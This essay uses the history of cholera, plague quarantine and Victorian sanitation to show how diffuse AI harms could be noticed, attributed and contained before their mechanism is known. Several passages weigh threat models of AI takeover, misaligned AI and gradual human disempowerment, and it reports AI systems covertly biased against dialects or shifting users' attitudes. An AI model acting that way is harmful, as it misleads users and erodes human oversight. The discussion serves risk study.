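# Detecting and containing AI-caused harm before anyone understands the mechanism

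## What it means to act on a harm without knowing its mechanism

People have often reduced a harm long before they could explain what caused it. In 1832 cholera killed 345 people in the English city of Exeter. Carriers there sold river water, nearly all of it from mill-streams below the mouth of a main sewer. A new waterworks then took its supply from two miles upstream, mainly because water had been scarce and expensive. When cholera returned in 1849, the city had about twenty cases, nearly half of them in strangers who died within days of arriving. The Italian scientist Filippo Pacini identified the bacterium that causes cholera in 1854, and Robert Koch announced it again to a more receptive audience in 1884. According to *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae*, people overlooked Pacini partly because they believed that bad air caused disease.

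The miasma theory held that disease comes from foul air given off by decaying matter. Cities that accepted it dug drains, cleared refuse and let air into crowded courtyards. Long before anyone had identified a germ, the rival theory, contagionism, held that disease passes from person to person or travels in goods, so contagionists relied on quarantine.

The citizens of Exeter had theories, but the one that guided most of their improvements was wrong. They drained and ventilated the city in the same years as they changed the water, so we cannot credit the water alone. They did not know the mechanism, the chain of steps by which a cause produces its effect. For cholera, the chain runs from one person's gut through a sewer into the drinking water, and then to whoever swallows it.

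### Noticing, attributing, containing

The Exeter outbreak shows that noticing a harm, attributing it and containing it can be done separately. Noticing a harm means seeing that something is happening more often than it should. Attributing it means showing that it comes from a particular source, such as one water company or one AI system, and how much of it does. Containing it means limiting its spread or size, whether or not anyone understands it. People in Exeter noticed cholera at once and contained it fairly well while its attribution was still in dispute. Containment was easier because a waterworks is a chokepoint, a place where one actor can stop an exposure for everyone downstream.

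Harm is harder to notice when it is familiar. In *On Certain Arrangements Made in the City of Glasgow, 1866*, Gairdner looked back on his years as the city's medical officer, when typhus was so constant that it no longer seemed extraordinary. The city's lawyers held that he could take no exceptional measures against it until hundreds of cases had become thousands, although he got almost autocratic powers against cholera, which had not yet arrived.

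Under Gairdner, Glasgow set aside a hospital for cholera, kept disinfectant depots open day and night, and sent 3,000 to 4,000 church volunteers from door to door. The city had also had clean water from Loch Katrine since 1859. About sixty-six people out of half a million caught true cholera. Gairdner gave much of the credit to the water, but with so many measures running together, his figures can't show how much each one helped. An eminent citizen complained that after all the fuss and expense the cholera "did not come". When containment works, fewer people fall ill, which leaves less evidence that it was needed.

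A diffuse harm is harder still, because it affects so many people or institutions that no single case stands out or proves the cause. A doctor could recognise typhus in a patient, but someone whose judgment has slipped a little after a year of relying on a chatbot shows no such definite signs.

### Where the steps can be hidden

With AI, the missing steps may lie inside the model. Training sets a language model's many numerical weights, and nobody writes its rules by hand. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found covert bias in language models against non-standard dialects. A tester can expose such a bias by making the same request in two dialects and comparing the answers, even without knowing which part of the network produces it.

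The unknown mechanism may lie in the person. The same article mentions an experiment in which writing with a biased model shifted people's own attitudes. We could have a record of every word the model produced and still not know why. The suggestions may have persuaded the writers, or the writers may have accepted them to save effort and later taken them for their own opinions. A warning label might help in one case and do nothing in the other.

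A harm's mechanism may also lie in the combined effect of many sensible decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, which it calls anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in learning it, so human skill declines and the takeover becomes more likely. An auditor could understand the AI system and each firm's reasons perfectly and still miss this feedback loop.

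People in this field also use "mechanism" more loosely, which can mislead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted reports of AI incidents into six "harm mechanisms". These are routes to harm, covering problems such as failures of human oversight, and someone can know the route without knowing the causal steps. In the same analysis, CSET found that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to a model's capabilities, so anyone looking for diffuse harms has to watch cheap, narrow systems as well as the most powerful ones.

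### AI compared with a pollutant

Epidemiologists study harms of unknown mechanism by starting from exposure, meaning who came into contact with the suspected cause, how much of it, and for how long. For a pollutant this is laborious but clear enough, because a rooftop monitor can measure its concentration in the air and the substance stays the same from year to year.

Parikh and colleagues name four properties that make AI a worse subject for this method. They claim that no other exposure combines all four, not that each is unique to AI. AI generates new content, so there is no fixed substance to sample. It also adapts to the user as they talk. Two teenagers who each spend an hour a day with the same chatbot receive different things, depending partly on their mood, so the exposure and the user's behaviour shape each other. AI works through several routes at once, since it changes what people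 read, what they do about their health and whom they confide in, and a study of one route will miss harm that comes through another. Finally, AI changes with each update, usually in ways users can't detect, so a twelve-month study of "chatbot use" may average over several different products. Chatbots that imitate people also make it hard for users to recognise that the system is changing them.

Changes to AI systems make their harms harder to study, but health services handle a similar problem with influenza, which changes from year to year, by sampling it continually. An update may even help researchers by creating a natural experiment, in which events outside their control expose similar groups differently. The larger obstacle is access to usage records, which AI companies hold. Parikh and colleagues contrast this with pollution and medicines, where governments compel reporting that outsiders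 can study.

The same paper borrows a distinction between personal and ambient exposure from air-pollution research. Personal exposure is direct, chosen use, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom or confiding in one. Ambient exposure reaches people through institutions and feeds whether they choose it or not, as when an insurer uses an algorithm to assess a claim, a hospital's system sets the wait in the emergency department, or a platform ranks the news. Someone who has never opened a chatbot can have plenty of ambient exposure, and a single update can change it for millions of people in different countries on the same day. Ambient exposure calls mainly for regulation, while the main remedies for personal exposure are education and changed habits.

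The paper acknowledges that the two kinds of exposure can overlap. A person scrolling through health advice selected by an algorithm has both at once. The paper also warns against taking the comparison with pollution too far. Unlike soot, AI does good as well as harm, and moderate use might help where heavy use hurts.

### Counting cases nobody can point to

A worked example can introduce the other terms researchers need to turn an exposure into evidence. Parikh and colleagues outline a study of whether a year of chatbot use causes depression in teenagers with no earlier diagnosis. The invented numbers below are for 20,000 teenagers, half of whom use a chatbot every day, grouped by whether they were already lonely when the year began.

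| Teenagers | Users | Cases among users | Non-users | Cases among non-users | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the start | 8,000 | 480 (6.0%) | 2,000 | 100 (5.0%) | 1.2 |
| Not lonely at the start | 2,000 | 24 (1.2%) | 8,000 | 80 (1.0%) | 1.2 |
| All | 10,000 | 504 (5.0%) | 10,000 | 180 (1.8%) | 2.8 |

Before researchers can count cases, they need a case definition, a fixed rule for what counts as one instance of the harm. In the sketch, a case is a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard depression questionnaire. If the researchers lowered the threshold to 9 halfway through the study, the number of cases would rise even if nobody's health had changed.

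Researchers calculate a rate by dividing the number of cases by the number of people exposed, which is the denominator. For Exeter, RAMM Time Trail's *Victorian City* gives a population of 28,000 in 1831, so the 345 cholera deaths came to roughly one inhabitant in eighty. The background rate is how often the harm would occur without the suspected cause, and researchers can estimate it from the non-users. Relative risk is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. In the bottom row it is 2.8, which looks alarming.

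Most of that is confounding, in which a third factor linked to both exposure and harm creates or hides an association. In this example, lonely teenagers are more likely to use the chatbot and more likely to become depressed whether or not they use it. Comparing users with non-users separately among lonely teenagers and among the rest lowers the relative risk to 1.2 in both groups. The users had 504 cases, while a group with the same mix of loneliness but no chatbot would have had 420. If loneliness is the only confounder, the chatbot accounts for the other 84.

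No doctor who sees one of the 504 patients can tell whether that patient is among the 84. The harm is diffuse because it can be seen only in the comparison. A diffuse harm can still be large. At the same rate, ten million users would have 84,000 extra cases a year.

Researchers rarely have the data on AI to fill in such a table. Most knowledge of AI use comes from the platforms' own logs, which cover only users; Parikh and colleagues compare this to studying smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Surveys can include non-users. One survey of 1,163 American adults found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose, but no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health. Non-users also encounter AI through feeds and institutions, and one person's use can alter what another person sees. If this ambient exposure does harm, the non-users' rate is higher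 than the true background rate, and the comparison makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

### How small harms enter the debate on catastrophe

Two accounts describe how many lesser harms like these could add up to severe outcomes. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk instead concerns sudden events, such as a takeover or an engineered plague.

Kulveit and colleagues call their scenario gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through ordinary improvements in AI, without any AI system plotting to take it. They argue that all three serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because all three need human work to run. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century. If AI replaces that labour, firms and governments face less pressure to look after people.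 A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for instance, has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losses of influence in one area then spread to others, as when companies use new wealth to influence the law. In the worst case, people can no longer get enough resources to survive.

Damage to individuals could contribute to the process. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, treats deference to a chatbot as harmless in itself but disempowering when it leaves someone with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgments that are not authentically their own. If teams of people and AI systems still outcompete people working alone despite these distortions, more and more important work will drift away from what people value.

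The main objection to the gradual disempowerment story, set out in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, is that its convincing versions are really cases of more familiar dangers. Either the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims people did not intend, or a few humans end up with the power. People would still own the capital when wages vanished, governments could tax whatever AI systems earned, and a slow problem leaves time to study it and respond. The essay gives a rough guess that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as those other catastrophes.

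The point about ownership is strong, but it mainly changes who loses rather than whether anyone does. The point about time is weaker because it assumes that people will notice the early stages, which Kulveit and colleagues expect rapid growth and visible prosperity to mask. The essay answers that truthful AI advisers would warn the people in charge, but a warning does not make rivals cooperate. In a discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a member of the Kulveit team imagined neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a brilliant and loyal AI diplomat, and was unsure whether the diplomats would end the race or find cleverer ways to continue it.

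*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes the accumulative hypothesis, in which many lower-severity disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. The paper's example is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and violated rights have left institutions brittle. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents, markets fail, distrust prevents a common response and regional conflicts grow into wars. Unlike gradual disempowerment, this scenario has an unmistakable final event, but the damage that left society unable to withstand it has already happened by then.

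Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the hypothesis is useless for prevention because nobody could track so many small interacting effects. She accepts that the complexity is real and calls for a network of monitors in each sector to watch for critical thresholds. This is a reasonable programme, but it does not yet meet the objection because she leaves open which early warning signals would show that a threshold was near.

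Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, faults both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He finds little in either about how societies argue, organise and fight back. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but their resistance only provokes governments into more of it. Jedlička adds that people act on their reading of a situation, which may be wrong. A bank, for example, can fail because its customers believe that it will. People might therefore oppose AI well before there is good evidence of harm, and they might oppose the wrong system. Fear of cholera led Glasgow to pay for hospitals and disinfectant, while action on typhus, which was already in the city, had to wait for stronger laws.

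## Quarantine before germ theory

Quarantine means separating people who seem healthy but may have been exposed to a disease until it is clear whether they will fall ill. European ports used it against plague from 1377, but nobody identified the plague bacterium until 1894, so for five centuries port officials tried to contain a disease whose mechanism they did not know. They had real successes against plague. The results were much worse when governments applied the same rules to cholera and yellow fever, mainly because those diseases spread differently.

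### Forty days

On 27 July 1377 the Great Council of Ragusa, the Adriatic trading city now called Dubrovnik, ruled that travellers from places with plague must spend thirty days in isolation before entering. According to *Learning from the past in the COVID-19 era*, the penalty for a citizen who went into the isolation area, or for anyone who took food to the travellers without the Council's permission, was to stay there for thirty days too. Ragusa depended on trade with the East, and *The Old Port of Dubrovnik* (2002) describes the decree as a way to keep that trade going when an epidemic would otherwise have stopped it.

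Venice opened a permanent plague hospital, or lazaretto, on an island in 1423, and in 1471 it made quarantine compulsory for people and goods. By then the isolation period had grown to forty days, *quaranta* in Italian. According to *Etymologia* (2013), the longer period may have worked better, or it may have been a reference to the forty days of the Flood and of Jesus' fast.

A ship also needed a bill of health, a certificate from its port of departure declaring the place free of infection. *From Crisis Management towards a Mediterranean Model?* (Pannier, 2023) describes the eighteenth-century routine at Ostend, in what is now Belgium. Pilots in a boat outside the harbour asked each captain where he had come from and whom he had met at sea, and checked the crew against the muster list. Officials soaked the ship's papers in vinegar before accepting them. A suspect ship then lay under guard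 in a side creek for forty days, or for less if it had a clean bill and a healthy crew. All of this depended on the captain's answers. During a storm in 1780, one captain said "Salonique" (Thessaloniki, in the Ottoman Empire), but the pilots heard "Salou" (a port near Barcelona), and the ship was in port before anyone noticed the mistake.

### A wrong theory and a useful rule

Most physicians thought that plague came from miasma, which they believed could stick to people, animals and cloth. Many people also saw plague as a punishment from God. *Monitoring migrations* (Pešalj, 2019), a study of the Habsburg-Ottoman border, finds that quarantine rested more on experience than on medicine. Officials had seen that isolating ships, houses and newcomers slowed epidemics, so they kept doing it.

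Believers in miasma sometimes credited the wrong part of the procedure. A 1739 instruction for Habsburg staff in plague-stricken Belgrade stated that thorough cleaning destroyed the poison completely and that the quarantine afterwards only humoured popular superstition. In *The Yellow Flag*, a history of Mediterranean quarantine, Chase-Levenson (2020) comes close to the opposite view. He judges most of the procedures irrelevant or gratuitous and credits the delay itself, which on several occasions kept plague inside a lazaretto when it could have spread further.

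The delay worked because an infected traveller usually falls ill within about a week, so during a wait of several weeks the illness appears where few others can catch it. Plague is a disease of rodents, and fleas carry it from them to people. The wait also gives infected rats and fleas in a cargo time to die, provided they don't get ashore first.

Habsburg officials tested goods by having cleaning servants put their arms into bales of cotton and sleep on packages of fur, to see whether they fell ill. In February 1768, three servants who had been sleeping on sheep fleeces at the Zemun station near Belgrade came down with bubonic plague. Their employers would have blamed miasma in the wool. Fleas are the likelier explanation, but the test still correctly showed that the cargo was dangerous.

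A quarantine can work even when the theory behind it is wrong, if it happens to block the actual route of transmission. The harm must also appear during the waiting period, and someone must control entry. A trial period for a new AI system might catch a fault that appears within weeks. It would probably miss a slow loss of judgment among people who rely on a chatbot, because they would show no obvious signs by the end of the trial. Withdrawing the system later raises other difficulties.

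### The Habsburg frontier

The Habsburg Monarchy had a much harder border to control. Its land border with the Ottoman Empire ran for about 1,800 kilometres, through forests and over mountains. Temporary cordons had failed to keep plague out of Vienna in 1712, and each new epidemic slowed or stopped trade that the government wanted to encourage. So from the late 1720s the government kept a permanent cordon, with soldiers along the line and, by the mid-1750s, eighteen quarantine stations. Travellers lived in separate rooms, each with a yard where a surgeon inspected them daily from a safe distance. If one person fell ill, everyone's quarantine started again.

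The standard wait depended on the danger reported from the other side, and in 1785 the government shortened it for people but not for goods.

| Reports from the Ottoman provinces | Standard wait | Wait for people after 1785 |
|---|---|---|
| No plague | 21 days | none |
| Suspicion of plague | 28 days | 10 days |
| Plague near the border | 42 days, or closure | 20 days |

Officials needed good information to apply a sliding scale, and they went to some trouble to get it. In November 1755 Johann Paitsch, director of the station at Pančevo, heard rumours of plague around Niš and Sofia. He gave a villager named Dimo Sifkovith sixty guldens for expenses and enough capital, most of it from friendly Greek merchants, to pass as a trader. Sifkovith travelled through the central Balkans, sending back reports, and returned in early January to say there was no epidemic. Paitsch could not rely on arriving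 travellers for this information, because they had reason to hide an outbreak that would lengthen their own wait. An Ottoman governor also suppressed news of plague in 1759 to protect his customs revenue, and merchants sometimes invented outbreaks to hurt their competitors.

Pešalj finds no major outbreak in the Habsburg lands between the founding of the cordon and the war of 1737, although plague was present somewhere in Ottoman Europe in roughly half the years of that century. Ten quiet years could be luck, but the war provides further evidence. As the armies retreated, officials had to keep moving the stations and guard posts, and in March 1739 plague reached Buda, the capital of Hungary. It died down after peace had fixed the border again. Armies also spread disease themselves, so the broken cordon can't fully explain the outbreak.

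Neighbouring Venetian Dalmatia escorted Ottoman caravans to the coast in healthy times and drew a cordon only when plague was near. It had epidemics in 1731, 1733, 1763–64, 1766, 1771 and 1783–84. Dalmatia differed from the Habsburg provinces in other ways, including its busy ports, but the comparison suggests that a permanent cordon worked better than an improvised one.

Even the permanent cordon had gaps. In *Administrative Capacity*, another chapter of the same study, Pešalj points out that sanitary officials supervised only the official crossings, which were tens of kilometres apart, and that hundreds of migrants could pass between them unnoticed. The cordon probably reduced the number of infected arrivals without stopping them all.

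Closing the border caused serious hardship for the people living beside it. When plague spread through Bosnia in 1763, Vienna closed that part of the border, which cut off grain to Lika, a poor district in Croatia. The health authorities told the War Council that food shortages were better than infection. Severe hunger followed, and the local commander feared that the whole population would emigrate.

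The waits also gradually grew longer. Under an order of 1766, cotton and wool could spend up to 168 days at some crossings. By 1769 the health authorities admitted that this was absurd, since Vienna's physicians agreed that plague would show within 21 days of contact. The waits probably grew because everyone notices a case that slips through, while only the merchant loses money from an unnecessary month's wait. Officials who do not know how a disease spreads also have no obvious point at which to stop adding days.

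The physician Adam Chenot had watched plague cases at the Transylvanian stations and concluded that people caught it only from the sick or from clothes the sick had recently worn. He did not know that fleas spread plague, but his observations were enough to show that the quarantines were too long. The medical faculty in Vienna rejected his proposal six times before Emperor Joseph II forced through the compromise of 1785. The government never formally codified it and applied it only on land, for fear that the Italian states would think Austria lax. Plague reached the border district of Srem in 1795, but the authorities contained it there.

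### Marseille, 1720

The plague that broke out in Marseille in 1720 killed between 40,000 and 50,000 of the city's almost 100,000 people. In the traditional account, it came on one ship, the *Grand Saint-Antoine*, which arrived from the Levant that May with an infected crew and a cargo of cotton. According to McCallam (2025), in *Humanimals*, merchants, magistrates and port officials appear to have colluded to give the ship an easier quarantine. Plague spread through the quarantine stations and reached the old town by July. Local officials at first called it a malignant fever, and the news took about two months to reach the rest of Europe.

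This story may not be true, though it would be a good warning against bending the rules. DNA from the teeth of victims in Provence suggests that the strain was already living in Europe and was apparently the same one that struck London in 1665. McCallam quotes another historian who rules out the Levant as the source and thinks it possible that no ship was involved. McCallam is more cautious, because the samples are few, nobody has found a population of wild rodents near Marseille that could have harboured the disease, and more than one strain may have caused the outbreak.

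The cordon that followed is better evidence, because judging it does not require knowing where the plague began. French officials controlled movement inside Provence and in the rest of the country, and let people through only if they had a health certificate and an essential reason to travel. Another 50,000 to 70,000 people died in Provence, but the epidemic never left the south-east. Slack (2021), in *The last great plagues in Europe*, thinks that quarantine may well have protected much of the rest of France, and parts of Germany during the Baltic epidemic a decade earlier. A stronger claim is hard to make because nobody knows how far the plague would have spread without these controls.

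### Why plague left Europe

Western Europe had no epidemic on that scale again. According to Pannier, most historians think Mediterranean quarantine played a pivotal part in this. Slack has doubts about the larger claim, because early genetic results suggest that new strains kept arriving from the East while others had probably been in the West for more than a century, and port quarantine couldn't keep out strains that were already there. He still thinks that the quarantines, taken together, made plague much less likely to return.

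The Ionian Islands, off the west coast of Greece, give some support to that middle position. *Venetian Rule and Control of Plague Epidemics on the Ionian Islands* counts eight epidemics there under Venetian rule in the seventeenth century and three in the eighteenth. Plague had not faded from the region, since the nearby Greek mainland had only fourteen years free of it in the entire eighteenth century. The sea cannot explain the decline either, because it had surrounded the islands all along. Venetian officials cut off all contact with the mainland during outbreaks, and the decline is about what one would expect if doing so helped, though eleven epidemics are a small sample.

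Quarantine could also make epidemics harder to contain. *Beyond the microbe* (Ogilvie, 2025) describes states that hid epidemics to protect trade or taxes, as Venice did in 1575, and harsh measures that drove people to conceal the sick. In September 1771 thousands of Muscovites protested against closures in the city. They invaded the Kremlin, killed an archbishop and destroyed two quarantine zones before the army suppressed them.

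### Cholera crosses the cordons

When cholera spread west around 1831, Russia, Prussia and Austria applied the rules they had used for plague. Baldwin's *Contagion and the State in Europe* describes how they sealed borders, isolated travellers and shut away the sick. By the autumn of 1831 cholera had nevertheless reached Berlin and Vienna, and it had killed Field Marshal Gneisenau, who commanded the Prussian troops on the Polish frontier. In St Petersburg a crowd stormed a cholera hospital, convinced that the doctors were poisoning people, and a riot broke out in Königsberg a few weeks later. Prussia and Austria began to dismantle their restrictions before the end of the year.

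Cholera travels mostly in water, as it did in Exeter, and many infected people have mild symptoms or none, whereas someone with plague is soon too ill to travel far. A boatman with cholera might feel well, spend the night in a village behind the cordon and contaminate its well. Rivers could also carry the disease past the guards. Russian troops marching into Poland to put down an uprising had cholera among them, and nobody quarantined them. In the towns, shutting a patient indoors did not stop a cesspit from draining towards the pump; that required better sewers and water supply.

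Quarantine failed against cholera because so much of the infection never passed through a quarantine station. The waiting period was long enough, since cholera symptoms appear within about five days. Some of the failure may also have had little to do with cholera itself. The lines were set up in a hurry, much like the ones plague had crossed in 1738 and 1739.

### Yellow fever and the mosquito

Officials in Atlantic and Mediterranean ports also used quarantine against yellow fever. Mosquitoes carry the virus, as American army doctors confirmed in Havana in 1900. A nurse can safely wash a patient and change the sheets, but a mosquito that bites the patient in the first days of the illness can infect somebody else it bites a week or two later.

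Isolating patients and airing their bedding therefore did almost nothing to block transmission. Mosquitoes could breed in a ship's water casks, so a long detention might keep the infection spreading among the sailors. If the ship was moored close to the quays, its mosquitoes could also reach the town. Holding it well offshore would have helped by keeping them away, though nobody at the time would have given that reason.

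All this made yellow fever useful to the opponents of quarantine. Barnes (2021), in *Beating the Dead Horse of Contagionism*, treats an oration that the American physician Charles Caldwell published in Philadelphia in 1807 as a classic statement of their view. Caldwell and his allies were right that the sick did not infect the people who touched them, but it did not follow that the disease arose locally from bad air or that a ship could not bring it.

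### The anticontagionist case

Anticontagionism, the belief that epidemic diseases arise from local conditions and do not pass from person to person, was strongest between the 1820s and the 1860s. The English writer John Bowring applied it to plague in *Observations on the Oriental Plague and on Quarantine*, arguing that plague was worst in low, cramped places and died out when people moved to healthier ground. He added that no quarantine could stop fish from swimming up and down the Danube. If quarantine did no good, its burdens on trade and travel were unjust.

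A reviewer replied in 1839 that ridicule settled nothing, and that Bowring needed to show plague getting through where officials had taken every precaution. That was a fair demand, and cases caught inside lazarettos counted against him. But his observation about moving house was probably sound, because a family that leaves an infested building leaves most of its rats behind.

The German physician Rudolf Virchow saw why evidence like this could not settle the argument. Doctors who treated typhus patients often caught typhus. According to Baldwin, Virchow reasoned that the doctors might have caught it from their patients, or that the same surroundings might have made both ill. In modern terms, place was a possible confounder. To separate the two explanations, someone would have needed to compare people who shared the same surroundings but differed in their contact with patients.

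The Ottoman Empire came closer to providing a test. It introduced quarantine in 1838, and according to Pešalj, plague disappeared from the Balkans in 1840, Syria in 1842, Anatolia in 1843 and Egypt in 1844, surviving only in a few remote pockets. In 1845 a reviewer of *Plague-Contagion in Egypt, and Its Source* credited the quarantines. Elsberg (1862), in *The Domain of Medical Police*, credited cleaner cities and called for a "dirt quarantine" instead. Egypt had done both. A dispatch quoted in a review of the *Rapport à l'Académie Royale de Médecine sur la Peste et les Quarantaines* describes officials separating the sick and confining their families while others widened streets and rebuilt soldiers' huts. Quarantine is the more likely explanation because plague disappeared quickly across very different provinces, and a government can isolate people far sooner than it can rebuild its cities.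 However, plague may already have been waning.

The anticontagionists were right about the costs of quarantine and its failure against cholera and yellow fever, but they were wrong to conclude that infection did not travel. A cordon can fail because there is no infection to stop or because the infection gets around it, as both of these diseases did.

In a 1948 essay, the medical historian Erwin Ackerknecht argued that so many educated people made that mistake because the scientific evidence was too even to decide the question and politics decided it instead. In his account, liberals and merchants leaned towards theories that left trade and travel free, while autocratic states and their officials leaned towards quarantine. Stern and Markel (2009), in *Disease etiology and political ideology*, consider his approach still valuable, although later evidence has complicated his thesis.

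Baldwin agrees with critics who find Ackerknecht's two camps of doctors too neatly divided. Most observers stood somewhere between the two, and many believed that a disease could arise locally and then become contagious. The politics of different countries does not fit Ackerknecht's account very well either. After bacteriologists had found the cause of cholera, Germany, an empire under a powerful monarch, joined Britain in opposing strict quarantine, while France, by then a republic, demanded it in the Middle East. According to the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology's *Comparing Pandemics (Part Two)*, Baldwin also reverses the explanation, arguing that what states learned from their own epidemics did much to shape their politics.

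Chase-Levenson finds that the decline of plague in the Middle East did at least as much to end compulsory quarantine in the Mediterranean as the anticontagionists' arguments in London or Paris. Once ships from Egypt and Syria stopped bringing plague, port officials had much less reason to hold them.

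## Sanitation under the miasma theory

British sanitary reformers of the 1840s held the miasma theory, so they tried to get foul-smelling filth out of houses as quickly as possible. In London this put more sewage into the Thames, which supplied much of the city's drinking water. A decade later Parliament acted on the same belief and paid for sewers that carried the sewage away, and the water became safer partly as a side effect.

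### Cleaner houses and a dirtier river

Edwin Chadwick, a lawyer and civil servant, published his report on the sanitary condition of British labourers in 1842. The report gave the average age at death as 17 for labouring families in Manchester and 38 for those in rural Rutland. Towns were deadlier than the countryside, but these averages exaggerated the difference because Chadwick did not divide deaths by the number of people alive at each age. A fast-growing town has many small children, so they make up more of its deaths and lower the average age at death, even if each child's risk is no higher.

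Chadwick's report still changed what local governments thought they could do. According to *The global sanitary revolution in historical perspective* (Gallardo-Albarrán, 2024), it shifted attention from people's habits to their surroundings. Chadwick recommended that each city build one system of pipes and sewers to bring in plenty of water and use it to carry waste away.

London had more than two million people at the time, and nearly every house stood over a cesspool. Labourers dug out the contents and carted them off, which kept much of the city's excrement out of the river. Flush toilets were already overloading the cesspools when the Metropolitan Commission of Sewers began replacing the cesspools with drains in the late 1840s. The commission, of which Chadwick was a leading member, also flushed out the old sewers. Its surveyors measured their progress by the amount of deposit they had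 shifted, tens of thousands of cubic yards, nearly all of which went into the Thames.

Several water companies drew water from the same river, some from the tidal stretch, where each rising tide brought sewage back upstream. About nine in ten London households had got their water from a company since 1830, so anything that entered the pipes could reach many people. The cholera epidemic of 1848 to 1849 killed about 14,000 Londoners.

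Nobody can say how many of those deaths the flushing caused. Cholera had killed thousands in London in 1832, before any of this work began, and the new toilets were also fouling the river. But the commission's flushing added more sewage to water that people drank. General squalor was a poor guide to where cholera would strike. *Cholera as a ‘sanitary test’ of British cities, 1831–1866* lists London, Portsmouth and Bristol among the worst-hit areas of 1849, but few of the manufacturing towns of Lancashire and Yorkshire.

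Chadwick lost his post in 1854, mainly because he had made enemies in Parliament and many people resented central government interference. The Health Foundation quotes *The Times*: "We prefer to take our chance with cholera than be bullied into health."

### The Great Stink

An 1852 act of Parliament gave the water companies until 1855 to stop drawing from the tidal Thames and required them to filter water for household use. Chemists then found less organic matter in the water of all nine companies, according to *Water Supply of London* (1857). The East London company's water, which had been the worst in 1851, fell from 4.12 grains per gallon that year to 1.09 by 1856.

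The Thames was still an open sewer. In the heat of July and August 1858 it smelled so bad that members of Parliament, who met beside it, could hardly work. Most of them thought the smell could make them ill. Engineers had been proposing remedies for years while officials argued about the cost, but within weeks Parliament gave the Metropolitan Board of Works the money and authority to begin.

The Board's chief engineer, Joseph Bazalgette, already had a plan. London's old sewers ran downhill to the Thames, so he built large new ones across their path, roughly parallel to the river, to intercept the flow and carry it east. The sewage flowed mostly by gravity, and steam engines lifted it from the lowest ground. The outfalls lay well beyond the built-up area and released the sewage, untreated, on the outgoing tide. This only moved the pollution, and people living near the outfalls complained.

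The summer of 1858 also tested the miasma theory, although few people saw it that way. If smell caused disease, disease should have been widespread that summer, but the physician William Budd later pointed out that fever and bowel complaints had been unusually rare. London built its sewers in response to the smell, which seems to have done little harm, but they also dealt with the water contamination that had been causing serious harm.

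### East London, 1866

By 1866 most of London's new sewer system was working, but the pumping station for the low-level sewer meant to drain the East End did not open until 1868. Cholera returned in the summer of 1866 and killed about 5,600 Londoners, most of them in the east.

*Cholera*, a first-hand recollection of the inquiry, describes how an investigator sent a man to inspect the waterworks. The man found nothing for two days, because the engineer assured him that the company was supplying its water as usual. On the third day he found a record of a pump repair in the company's books. While a large pump was out of order, the company had sent unfiltered water into the district, starting two days before the cholera broke out. The investigator was already convinced that water was to blame, which is a reason for caution, but this evidence came from records he had no hand in writing.

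The earlier chemical tests could not have given a warning, because they measured organic matter, and a chemist in 1856 had no way to detect the cholera bacterium. A good result on one day also could not guarantee that every gallon would go through the filter ten years later.

London had no cholera epidemic after 1866, and Bazalgette's sewers usually get the credit. The 1866 outbreak does not show how much they deserve, because the affected district's sewage still drained into local rivers and its water had also bypassed the filter. The outbreak closely matched the area that one water company supplied, which suggests that the water carried the disease into homes. The missing sewer helps explain how the disease got into the water.

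### Hamburg and Altona, 1892

Two neighbouring German cities later provided a much clearer comparison. Hamburg had built sewers in 1842 and waterworks in 1849, earlier than most of Europe. It took its water from the River Elbe upstream of the city and did not filter it. Altona, which belonged to Prussia, took its water from downstream of Hamburg. *The Book World of Medicine and Science* (1893) reports that the river had received the sewage of nearly 800,000 people by that point, but Altona filtered the water through sand.

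Cholera broke out in Hamburg in August 1892 and lasted about ten weeks.

| City | Water from the Elbe | Population | Cholera deaths | Deaths per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Taken above the city, unfiltered | about 640,000 | about 8,600 | about 134 |
| Altona | Taken below the city, filtered | about 143,000 | a little over 300 | about 22 |

The relative risk was about six. The effect of the water was probably larger than that, because people from Altona worked and drank in Hamburg, and some of them must have caught cholera there.

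Whole cities differ in many ways, so the border between these two was more informative than the totals. *History of Sanitation* quotes Robert Koch, who investigated the epidemic, on a street that formed part of the boundary. Cholera struck the Hamburg side and spared the Altona side, and the only difference Koch could detect was the water supply. One crowded court inside Hamburg got its water from an Altona main, and it also escaped cholera. According to *History of Sanitation*, the owners later advertised the Altona water in large type on a notice of rooms to let.

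The filters needed constant care. When one of them froze that winter, cholera appeared in Altona too. That small outbreak is useful evidence, because the city's people and soil were the same as before and only the filtration had failed.

### Pettenkofer's soil

Max von Pettenkofer, a chemist in Munich and the leading hygienist in Germany, did not accept that drinking water explained the epidemic. He agreed that cholera involved a germ but thought it had to ripen in damp, polluted soil, which then gave off the poison that made people ill. He had argued for decades that Munich should have sewers and a supply of clean spring water. He wanted the water in order to keep the ground clean, and he had calculated how much money the city would save if fewer people fell sick.

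In October 1892, Pettenkofer, aged 73, swallowed a culture of live cholera bacteria after taking soda to neutralise his stomach acid. He had several days of diarrhoea and recovered. He took this as proof that the germ alone could not cause cholera, but the evidence was weak because cholera is often mild. One of his pupils repeated the experiment and became considerably sicker. Pettenkofer was right that the same germ does not make everyone equally ill, but this was not evidence for his theory that cholera also depended on the soil.

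The border between Hamburg and Altona was a better test of his theory. If polluted soil produced the poison, houses on opposite sides of a street should have fared alike, and the court supplied with Altona water should have suffered as much as its neighbours.

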